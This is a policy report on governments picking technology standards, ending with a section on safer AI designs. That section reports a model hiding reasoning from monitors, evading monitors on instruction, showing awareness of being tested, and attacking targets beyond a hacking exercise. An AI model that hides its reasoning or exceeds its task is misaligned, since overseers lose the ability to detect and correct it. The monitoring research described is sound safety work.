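At the end of November, ecomento's *Verbrenner-Aus* (2026) expected the full Parliament to vote in December and then negotiate with national governments. Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026) notes that the 100 per cent target remains law until those negotiations finish.

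### American broadband grants

In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion to extend fast internet service, in a programme that at first favoured fibre-optic cable. In June 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the rules so that satellite and wireless firms could compete more equally. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Chief Credited Program Overhaul for $21 Billion in BEAD Savings* (2026) reports that fibre's share of the planned locations fell from about 80 to 65 per cent. Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, attributed its $21 billion saving to neutrality between technologies and to more firms taking part.

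Roth was praising her own policy, and part of the saving may not last. The owner of a fibre line can raise its speed later by replacing the equipment at each end, but a bidder gets little credit for that if the test is a minimum speed today. But running a cable to a remote farmhouse can cost far more than the family would pay for the extra speed. Verdict's *Small US fibre ISPs get cold feet on federal broadband program* (2026) reports that some fibre builders have turned down awards because costs rose and the bidding had pushed prices too low.

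The dispute has shifted to enforcement. SpaceX won nearly 475,000 locations for its Starlink satellites but objected to the financial reports and penalties that states wanted in their contracts. It had also argued that reserving capacity for individual homes was impractical on a shared network. Broadband Breakfast's *Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money But Keeping Locations* (2026) reports that federal officials offered a compromise on 23 November 2026, in which SpaceX gives up roughly $636 million but keeps the locations and promises to meet the minimum standard. A state that refuses must find another provider at a comparable cost.

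*Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal* (Neenan, 2026) quotes the fibre industry's warning of up to 14 years of dependence on one provider "with limited accountability if service falls short". The industry wants the business for itself, but the point is sound. Satellite users share capacity, so a speed test at noon may be a poor guide to evening speeds. A minimum standard also does little for a household if the provider faces no penalty for missing it.

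### The USB-C charger

The European Union chose a design mandate for chargers. *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) requires phones, tablets and other small devices that charge by cable to have a USB-C socket. It took effect for most of them in December 2024 and for laptops in April 2026. A performance standard could not have made chargers interchangeable, because two phones might both charge in an hour and still need different cables.

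The officials chose USB-C when it was already common and years of voluntary agreements had reduced the number of rival chargers, so they ran little risk of picking a bad connector. Tech Times' *EU Now Requires All Laptops Sold to Have At Least One USB-C* (2026) cites official estimates that the common charger could save consumers up to €250 million a year. These are forecasts, and a report on the effects of selling devices without chargers is not due until 28 December 2026.

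The larger worry is that the directive will still require the connector after it becomes obsolete. The directive deals with this better than the GSM directive did. The Commission can change the technical specification on its own unless the Parliament or the Council objects within two months, a period either can extend to four. Manufacturers may add other charging methods as long as the standard one still works fully, and a device that charges only wirelessly needs no socket.

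The regular reviews, however, concern which products to add. The first, the European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), came out in June, six months late. It rejected electric toothbrushes, because moisture can short-circuit the closely spaced pins, but found that the rules could extend to drones, virtual-reality headsets, game controllers and wearables such as smartwatches. Including wearables would save buyers an estimated €52 million a year and cost manufacturers €23 million, but would create 116 tonnes more electronic waste, since makers already sell most of them without a charger.

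Nobody is required to check every five years whether a better connector exists. When the Commission considers one, it must take account of market acceptance, which will be hard for a new connector to gain while every phone in Europe has to carry the old one. Improvements are most likely to come from the industry group that writes the USB specifications, which has already raised the maximum power from 100 to 240 watts. A completely different design would probably have to succeed first in another country, or in products the mandate does not cover.

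## Common standards, picked winners and the record of both

The European Union could require USB-C sockets without proving that USB-C was the best connector, because most of the benefit comes from everyone having the same one. Britain could not justify choosing the advanced gas-cooled reactor in the same way. Nuclear stations of different types can run side by side, so the quality of the design mattered much more. People arguing about whether governments can choose technology often confuse setting a common standard with picking the best design.

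### When any agreed choice will do

Suppose two firms are about to launch products that are useful only if they work together. If both use variant A, the first firm gains 3 and the second gains 2. If both use B, the first gains 2 and the second gains 3. If they use different variants, neither gains anything.

If both firms choose their own favourite, or both choose the other's, they get nothing. Suppose they must choose at the same time without conferring, and each picks its favourite 60 per cent of the time. Neither firm can then do better by changing only its own behaviour, but they choose the same standard only 48 per cent of the time and gain 1.2 each on average. If an official tosses a coin and announces the result, each firm gains 2.5 on average, and even the loser of the toss gets 2.

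Talking also helps firms agree on a standard. In 1988 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared a committee with a market in which one firm moves first and hopes the other will follow. The committee was slower but more likely to end with a single standard, and a committee whose members could also act alone did better still.

Now suppose quality matters more than matching. Variant A is worth 10 to any firm that uses it and B is worth 4, but nobody knows yet which is better. Matching adds only 1 for each firm.

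| Outcome | Joint gain when matching matters most | Joint gain when quality matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 5 | 22 |
| Both use B | 5 | 10 |
| One uses each | 0 | 14 |

An official who requires B now leaves the firms worse off than if they had never agreed. If the game ends after one round, a mandate chosen by coin toss is still better on average, at 16 against 14. But firms that choose differently find out which variant is better. If they play a second round and can switch without loss, they gain 14 and then 22, or 36 in all. The coin toss gives 44 or 20 over two rounds, an average of 32, because an official who has required B everywhere never sees A in use and so doesn't learn to switch. A mandate is therefore justified only if the official picks the better variant more than two times in three.

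If A is the first firm's patented design, a match on A might give the first firm 5 and the second 0, so the second would have no reason to agree. An official's choice then moves money from one firm to the other, and both will lobby over it. Both games also include only the firms' gains, but customers' needs may differ so much that two standards serve them better than one. Greenstein gives the example of computer networks, where one standard suits an office and another suits a city.

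### American plugs for electric cars

The United States recently tried to use federal funding to solve a coordination problem in electric-car charging. Tesla's cars used its own charging plug, while most other carmakers had adopted the Combined Charging System (CCS). In 2021 Congress set aside $5 billion for fast chargers along main roads. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements* (2023) set minimum standards for the stations. Every fast-charging port had to have a permanently attached CCS plug, according to the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *Charging Connector*. Station owners could add a second plug if its design was not proprietary, according to Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Department of Transportation Finalizes EV Charging Infrastructure Rules* (2023).

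Tesla had published its design in November 2022, three months before the final rule, and renamed it the North American Charging Standard, or NACS. Ford announced in May 2023 that it would adopt the plug, and within a year nearly every large carmaker in the American market had done the same. In December 2023 the engineering body SAE International published a specification for it, J3400.

The federal rule changed more slowly. Electrek's *US gov't may update EV charger subsidy rules for newly-certified NACS port* reports that the highway agency promised to ask for comments on the new plug. A year later the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2024) confirmed that stations could offer J3400 as long as they also had CCS, which the rules had always allowed. New guidance in August 2025 kept the CCS requirement. Climate Solutions Law describes the requirement as the most consistent complaint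 in the public comments, because carmakers had moved away from CCS. Even CharIN, an industry association that promotes CCS, asked the agency to recognise J3400 explicitly.

The government had a reasonable case for choosing CCS in early 2023, since nearly every carmaker except Tesla used it and Tesla's plug had only just stopped being proprietary. But most electric cars on American roads were Teslas, and the industry eventually adopted Tesla's plug.

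The mistake, if it was one, did little harm. A station can have both plugs, and adapters are fairly simple because cars with the new plug use the same signals as CCS. The requirement also protects people who bought CCS cars. The government had spent slowly too, and Jalopnik's *Federal EV Tax Breaks Vanished, But Taxpayer Dollars Still Aid Charging Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the money was still uncommitted when the Trump administration reviewed the programme.

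Drivers in North America still use two plugs, CCS and NACS. *$41M could bring 40 new EV fast-charging sites to Minnesota* (Lewis, 2026) describes state grants for stations that have both. The charging company EVgo had installed nearly 100 NACS connectors by the end of 2025 and planned to pass 500 during 2026 (EVgo, 2026). It expects more than 80 per cent of new electric cars in North America to be compatible with them by 2030. The European Union, by contrast, has required a version of CCS at new public fast chargers since 2017, and Tesla fitted that plug to its European cars.

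The American episode shows that an industry can agree on a standard without a mandate if one firm has a large enough network and will give up control of its design. Greenstein had already written in the 1990s that a contest between standards can end with one network winning and its sponsor losing control of it. Federal funding may have pushed Tesla to give up control, since a proprietary plug could not qualify for the money, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

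### The case against picking winners

Many critics of industrial policy accept common standards, such as a shared plug, but object when a government backs a particular firm or technology on its merits. Charles Schultze, formerly President Carter's chief economic adviser, argued in a 1983 article, "Industrial Policy: A Dissent", that "we actually know precious little about identifying, before the fact, a “winning” industrial structure". He added that nobody had clear criteria for deciding which older industries to rescue. *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2020) reprints the passage with approval. ITIF (2021), a think tank that favours industrial policy, blames Schultze's article more than any other for the failure of the United States to adopt a coherent industrial policy.

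Besides their own ignorance, officials have to contend with getting much of their information from the firms that want the money. Once a programme starts, the suppliers and workers it pays will fight to keep it. A minister can also keep funding a bad design with public money after a private investor would have run out. Cancelling the project means admitting a mistake now, whereas most of the bill for continuing falls to a successor. A government could therefore lose far more than a private investor even if its initial choice were just as good.

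In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and Banks tested this argument on six American programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They concluded that politics limits the pursuit of efficiency so severely that the country had never had an effective national programme of commercial research. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes this conclusion to argue against such programmes altogether.

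Linda Cohen drew finer distinctions in Michaud's *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, a newspaper interview. She said that only the satellites had repaid their cost, though she also counted solar cells as a technical success. She considered the other four to be failures because the government did not change them after learning that they probably would not work, rather than because they made no money.

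Her main example was the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. Breeder reactors make more nuclear fuel than they use, which seemed valuable in the 1960s, when planners expected fast-growing electricity demand, scarce uranium and a boom in ordinary reactors. By 1975 all three forecasts had failed, but the government kept trying to build Clinch River for another eight years. As its estimated cost rose, officials cut the breeder research that might have been useful later. Contractors all over the country had a share of the work. Cohen observed that scientists, too, had learned to protect a project by making it "big enough that it becomes a monster in its own right".

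### Replies to the critics

Defenders often answer that markets also get stuck with bad technology, but their standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker than it looks. Paul David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001) reports that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy study and found that Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and may well have helped to run the tests. A more careful government study in 1956 found that retraining would never repay its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis say that nobody has convincingly documented a case of harmful lock-in.

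Lewin is sympathetic to them, and their standard of proof is demanding. AM stereo is better evidence that markets can fail, because stations and manufacturers could not agree on a standard for eleven years. But that was a coordination problem, so it does not show that officials can tell a good reactor from a bad one.

A better reply is that critics judge each project separately when they should judge the whole portfolio. Juhász and colleagues compare two US government loans, one to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt, and a similar one that helped Tesla survive. They also cite Fundación Chile, a Chilean development body that reportedly covered the cost of all its ventures with the gains from four, including salmon farming. A government that never backed a failure would be taking too few risks. Hart's *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017) likewise calls for a diverse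 portfolio of US energy demonstration projects.

The government lost more than $500 million on Solyndra. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan, but the interest could not cover that loss, and most of the gain from Tesla's success went to its shareholders. The portfolio argument therefore depends on benefits to the public, such as cleaner cars arriving sooner, or on the government taking shares. Cohen's six programmes might also look better if judged as a portfolio, since solar power has become far more important than it was in 1991, though American research deserves only part of the credit.

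Juhász and colleagues conclude that a government does not need to pick winners consistently if it can stop supporting the losers. They concede that this is hard, and that officials kept supporting Solyndra long after its prospects had collapsed.

The third reply comes from recent studies that try to isolate the effect of a policy. In one, Réka Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade, from 1806 to 1813. The blockade protected some French regions from British cotton yarn much better than others, for reasons unrelated to their suitability for spinning. Juhász estimated the effect of protection by comparing how much mechanised spinning capacity grew in better-protected and less-protected regions. The better-protected regions added more, and they kept their advantage after the blockade ended. France as a whole went from being a net importer of cotton textiles to a net exporter, though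 the study cannot show that the blockade caused this.

This is good evidence that temporary protection can establish an industry, but Napoleon was not trying to choose a spinning technology. Schultze could accept this and still doubt that officials would know which industry to protect. South Korea's drive for heavy industry in the 1970s is a closer test. The government chose the sectors largely for military reasons, after the World Bank and others had refused to fund them. Nathan Lane found that the chosen sectors raised their output and productivity, and that the industries they supplied gained too. But a study of steel policies across many countries found that, in developing countries with such policies, industries that used steel exported less successfully. Juhász and colleagues think the Korean drive was almost certainly exceptional.

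American public research has also had lasting effects. During the Second World War, the government chose technologies to develop, such as radar and penicillin, and its spending shaped where Americans innovated for decades. It also chose which technologies to develop through NASA, which received 0.7 per cent of national income in the mid-1960s. Nobody can observe what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Aghion, David and Foray (2007) add in *Linking Policy Research and Practice in ‘STIG Systems’* that results from a small trial may not hold when a government expands it to a whole economy.

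### Arranging the exit in advance

If governments' worst habit is sticking with failing projects, they can guard against it before they start. Juhász and colleagues recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an explicit way to reverse course. An exit clause can combine all three. For the Clinch River breeder reactor, Congress could have written down the forecasts of electricity demand, uranium supply and reactor orders, and required a new vote if they proved wrong. That vote would have come by 1975.

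Unlike a review, an end date stops a policy unless somebody renews it. The GSM directive had a review, in the form of a duty to report on it, and the band stayed closed for 22 years. The American tax credit for blending ethanol had an end date, and Congress renewed the credit several times before letting it lapse at the end of 2011. A strong lobby can still win renewal, but it has to do so each time the policy is due to expire. In this case, the ethanol quota, which continued, had also made the credit less important to its supporters.

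Exit clauses discourage investment. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will earn 15 a year for ten years, or 150 in total, if the policy lasts. A firm that expects the policy to last will build it. If the firm instead sees a 70% chance that a review will end the policy after five years, its expected earnings fall to 97.5 and it will not build. The government can promise that existing factories may continue under the old terms, but this can weaken the exit clause, as it did when Congress exempted existing ethanol plants from the emissions threshold.

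Ending a compatibility standard on a fixed date would bring back the original confusion, so it is usually better to allow a successor alongside it, as the American charging rule did with a second plug.

### Eight choices compared

| Choice | Type | Rivals tested | Timing | Who bore the loss or risk | Exit clause | Result | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM, Europe, 1987 | Compatibility standard | Yes, eight prototypes | Before sales began | Backers of wideband, later 3G users | Report only | Very wide use | Medium |
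| CDMA, Korea, early 1990s | Standard and industrial bet | No side-by-side trial | Before commercial use | Operators and manufacturers | None known | Early service, strong home industry | Medium |
| Digital television, US, 1996 | Compatibility standard | Yes, in laboratories | Before sales began | Owners of old sets, taxpayers | None, but a voluntary successor since 2017 | Worked, with weaker reception than Europe's method | Medium |
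| Exhaust limits, US, 1970 | Performance standard | Yes, after the law passed | Before a product was ready | Carmakers and buyers | One-year delay on evidence | Much cleaner cars | High |
| CFC phase-out, 1987 | Ban with open substitutes | Unevenly | Before most substitutes were ready | Equipment owners, the climate | Limits adjustable by vote | Ozone recovering, extra warming from HFCs | High on CFCs, medium on substitutes |
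| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 | Research programme | No | While ordinary chips were improving fast | Taxpayers | Fixed term, slightly extended | Trained researchers, no successful machine | High on the machines |
| Gas-cooled reactors, Britain, 1965 | State purchase | Bids on paper | Before a full-size one had run | Electricity customers, taxpayers | None | Very late and over budget | High on delay, medium on the alternative |
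| Ethanol quota, US, 2007 | Volume quota | No | Corn mature, cellulosic unproven | Drivers, livestock farmers | Waivers for shortfalls | Plenty of corn ethanol, little cellulosic | Low on climate, high on cellulosic |

Testing seems to help. For GSM, American digital television and exhaust controls, people tested working versions of the rivals before the choice became very expensive to reverse, and all three turned out reasonably well. The British reactor and the Japanese computer had no such test. But Korea succeeded without one, and CBS's colour television system failed in the market after winning its demonstrations in 1950.

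The compatibility standards also did better than the attempts to pick a superior technology, as we would expect from the two games. There are exceptions here too. Europe's HD-MAC was a compatibility standard, but nobody needed it by the time it was ready. France picked a reactor type and did well, though it chose one that other countries had already bought.

Mistakes tended to last when an organised group benefited from them and the people paying were scattered. Corn ethanol fits this pattern best, and Britain's reactors fit it fairly well. Japanese taxpayers were just as scattered, but the Fifth Generation project ended roughly on schedule. It had a fixed term, borrowed staff who returned to their companies, and no factories or farms that depended on it. The way the project ended is therefore a better model than its choice of hardware.

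These cases don't establish a rule, because famous cases are a biased sample. The table also depends on which examples were chosen from each industry. If it used HD-MAC instead of American digital television, Japan's PDC instead of Korea's CDMA, and France's reactors instead of Britain's, compatibility standards would lose most of their advantage.

Luck could produce such patterns too. Suppose half of all government choices succeed, whatever the method. Three choices that share some feature will then all succeed one time in eight. Someone who checks four unrelated features, each shared by three choices, has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one that seems to guarantee success.

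Eight cases can still refute a sweeping claim. CDMA and the French reactors show that governments sometimes pick well, and Clinch River shows that they sometimes persist with a choice after the reasons for it have gone. To estimate how often each happens, researchers would need a list that includes the forgotten choices. A database described by Juhász and colleagues is a start. It covers about 18,000 industrial policy measures from 2010 to 2022, which a language model identified from written descriptions. But a subsidy to one firm and a plan for a whole shipbuilding industry each count as one measure, and the database does not record whether either succeeded.

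## AI designs proposed as safer, and how they could be compared

Governments that tested working versions of rival phone and television systems mostly chose reasonably well. A regulator trying to steer AI towards a safer design would want similar tests, but developers have built only some of the proposed designs.

Most leading AI systems are large language models, networks of artificial neurons that learn to predict text. Developers then reward them for completing tasks and connect them to tools such as web browsers, so they can act as agents without a person directing each step. The rival designs would keep a model's reasoning readable, stop it from acting, constrain it with mathematical proofs, simplify the connections between its neurons or confine it to one job.

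### Reasoning in text or in vectors

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second program, the monitor, can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such monitoring gives developers a valuable but fragile safety check.

Their argument starts from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token up through a stack of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the stack has layers, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back. It therefore has to write out some of its reasoning on hard enough problems. It often does so on easier problems too, but a monitor cannot rely on that.

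Researchers have found two ways to move more of the reasoning inside the network, where it is done in vectors, or lists of numbers. The milder way is to use a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a family of these called Ouro (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). The larger Ouro model has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token goes through 192 layers of calculation. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more calculation before each token.

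The more radical method replaces the written steps altogether. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes LOTUS, which sets aside a block of vectors for each step, refines all the blocks together and writes only the answer. Earlier methods of this kind did worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a model with three billion parameters, LOTUS came within one percentage point of written reasoning on school maths problems. It finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as a model that wrote terse mathematical working, and 6.9 times as fast as one that wrote sentences.

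If LOTUS works equally well in much larger models, a developer who kept to readable text would give up that speed. Looping mainly saves memory. Zhu and colleagues report that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. But running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes more arithmetic than running 8 billion once. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) presents looping as a way to improve accuracy by using more computing power. A specially trained Ouro model scored 26.7 per cent on a hard maths competition, against 3.3 per cent for an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters that did less calculation per token.

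Researchers can sometimes read the vectors. Each LOTUS vector was trained to predict the matching token of a written solution, and Fan and colleagues could afterwards recover most of the solution from the vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers can also interpret and steer the vectors that other methods produce, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the LOTUS vectors are readable because they were trained to match written solutions. If a developer later rewarded the model only for correct answers, nothing in that training would keep the vectors close to words.

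### Whether a monitor can use what it reads

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a test that outsiders can run. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and completeness (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). The paper applies the test only to correct answers to hard problems, where a model should have to write out its reasoning. Five models scored between 97 and 100 per cent of the maximum for legibility and between 95 and 99 per cent for completeness.

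Scores this high leave little room to tell designs apart. The outsider also needs the full chain of thought, but some companies release only a summary. An explanation can also be clear and complete but leave out what determined the answer.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested for such omissions. In five of their eight tasks, they gave a model the right answer, presented as a user's guess, and asked a monitor whether the chain of thought showed that the model had relied on it. If a model gets 40 per cent of questions right without the guess and 80 per cent with it, at least half of its correct answers with the guess must be due to the guess. If the monitor detects reliance in 30 per cent of all the correct answers given with the guess, the score is 30 divided by 50, or 60 per cent.

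They ran the smaller Ouro model at its usual four loops and at eight, with an instruction not to reveal that it was using the guess. On three tasks the score fell:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks it changed little. A looped model from another developer was no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without the instruction to conceal, it averaged 81 per cent, while six ordinary models averaged between 67 and 77. The seven models were trained differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the first. Together the results suggest that extra loops can hide reasoning on some tasks, but that a looped model is not necessarily harder to monitor than an ordinary one. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

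The score also ignores false alarms, so a regulator using it would give 100 per cent to a monitor that flagged every answer.

Monitors can also fail when they have the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. For one model, their majority verdict matched the human grade 42 per cent of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a model is open to oversight should state which links in the argument they tested and which they assumed.

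### Why monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra's network uses looping. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and take it further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, said that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

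OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra carried out tasks and Sol, acting as the monitor, answered questions about them, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether Astra had cheated. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears, so flagging everything does not help.

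| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, and some were almost empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, but in two of the tests it remained even in long chains. In those tests, a change made by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like independent reasons for them.

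Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling the form of its reasoning when a user asked it to, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 61 per cent of the time and Sol 16 per cent. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable, because a model that can shape its chain of thought could also make it misleading. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

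OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause this increase in control. Outsiders cannot check this, because they would need a second Astra trained without loops. OpenAI found that the increase coincided with a greater ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can manage this way may have become about ten times longer.

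The case for readable reasoning may weaken over time. Korbak and colleagues expected monitoring to work best on tasks where a model has to think aloud, and they warned that fewer tasks would require this as models improved. Requiring models to reason in text instead of vectors would slow this decline but probably not stop it.

### An AI that answers but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would not be an agent, meaning it would have no goals of its own and would not take actions in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

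They argue that most of the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals, since a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. A system that only estimates what is true would not have those reasons. It could still help scientists, and it could check ordinary agents' actions by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

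The guard would make an agent less useful. Suppose the agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guard judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It stops 99 of the harmful actions but also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, which people would have to review or do without. A pure Scientist AI has a bigger drawback, because it only advises, and customers increasingly pay for systems that finish the job.

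An outsider could test part of the claim by asking the system thousands of questions whose answers later become known. Events it gave a 20 per cent chance should happen about 20 per cent of the time. This test would show little about its estimates of catastrophes, which have no track record. It also would not show that the system had no goals, since a system with goals could answer ordinary questions honestly.

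A programmer could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a few lines of code. The code would query it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The Scientist AI's safety therefore depends on who controls access to it as well as on how it works.

Bengio also co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' warning about internal reasoning and Zhu and colleagues' paper on looped models, so even a leading advocate of safer design has worked on several of the rivals.

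### Systems with formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof may give certainty or only an upper limit on the risk.

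For example, an AI might control the water in a 100-litre tank. In the world model, at most 5 litres enter the tank each minute and the valve takes one minute to close. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. A safeguard checks the level every minute and closes the valve if the level is 90 litres or more. If the level is just under 90 at one check, it is under 95 at the next and under 100 when the valve has closed. The tank therefore cannot overflow, whatever the AI does with the valve at lower levels.

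This proof works even if nobody understands the AI, and a more capable AI cannot break it as long as the world model is right. But the world model is wrong if a storm sends in 10 litres a minute. The level can then reach almost 110 litres and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no error.

An outsider can check a proof with a small, trusted program, which makes this the easiest of the safety claims to test in theory. Checking the world model is far harder. Engineers can describe a tank well and a power grid fairly well, but nobody has a mathematical model of how advice affects the person who reads it. A capable AI might also find ways to influence the world that the modellers left out.

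Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The one for seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs should reduce that work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme aimed to develop tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to try them in fields such as energy and transport. Such methods suit those fields much better than they suit a general-purpose assistant.

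### Sparse networks and narrow systems

In an ordinary neural network, almost every neuron connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated calculations. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced nearly all the connections to zero during training. The network then had to do each task with few parts, and the researchers could trace completely how it did some of them. One small circuit detects whether a piece of code opened a quotation with a single or a double mark and closes it with the same one.

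A third party with a copy of the network could test such an explanation by switching off everything outside the circuit, then switching off only the circuit. If the explanation is right, the network should still do the task in the first case and fail in the second. However, the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability. Gao and colleagues had also not kept the circuits simple in networks with more than tens of millions of active connections. If ordinary models keep improving quickly, sparse ones could be overtaken, as the special processors of Japan's Fifth Generation project were.

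Narrow systems do one job. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It does not make plans or hold conversations, and it is no less capable in its field than a general system. But a country that allowed only narrow systems would go without most of what people now use AI for, such as writing letters.

Outsiders can test a narrow system more thoroughly than a general one because it accepts fewer kinds of input. But a narrow system can still be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported that they had changed a program meant to avoid toxic molecules so that it sought them instead, and within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 that might be lethal. A general agent can also use narrow systems as tools, and the combination is no longer narrow.

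### How much depends on the architecture

Sceptics argue that training and deployment matter more than architecture, and some of the evidence from Astra supports them. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. The same model did so in 2 of 500 runs when the only change was that the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly.

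OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 simulated tasks based on its employees' work. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes in training. If so, training made Astra safer in one respect while it was becoming harder to monitor. But the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, so some of the apparent improvement may be misbehaviour it did not detect. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

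Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which for 54,218 trials is about 1 in 18,000. Even if the monitor missed nothing, a model that performed 10 million such tasks a day could take an action of this kind up to about 550 times a day. Tests of ordinary use cannot rule out rare disasters in any design, which is the best argument for designs whose safety rests on a proof or on an understanding of how they work.

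Architecture still matters because it determines which checks are possible. A monitor can't read a reasoning step that the model never wrote down, whatever instructions the model is given. A fair comparison would train two models, one of each design, on the same data with the same computing power, and measure both safety and usefulness. Comparing small models would be affordable, but the results might not hold for larger ones. Internal reasoning matched written reasoning in very small models, fell behind above a billion parameters, and caught up at three billion only with a new method.

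The comparison should also continue after the first results. American regulators made carmakers show that a new model would still meet the exhaust limits after 120,000 miles. The equivalent for AI would be to test each design again after its developer has trained it further for performance and connected it to tools. Those changes may shorten a readable chain of thought or turn a system that only answers questions into an agent.

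## How regulators could steer AI design

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States leave the choice of architecture to developers. They mostly require developers to provide information about models and their risks.

### What the law requires now

Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025. It must state the model's architecture and number of parameters, but the Act does not prescribe an architecture. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they tell regulators about developments that could weaken safeguards. One of the code's examples is a model whose chain of thought is harder for people to read, which the Act does not forbid outright.

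California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes both as consisting mainly of transparency requirements. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls and external auditors but is voluntary.

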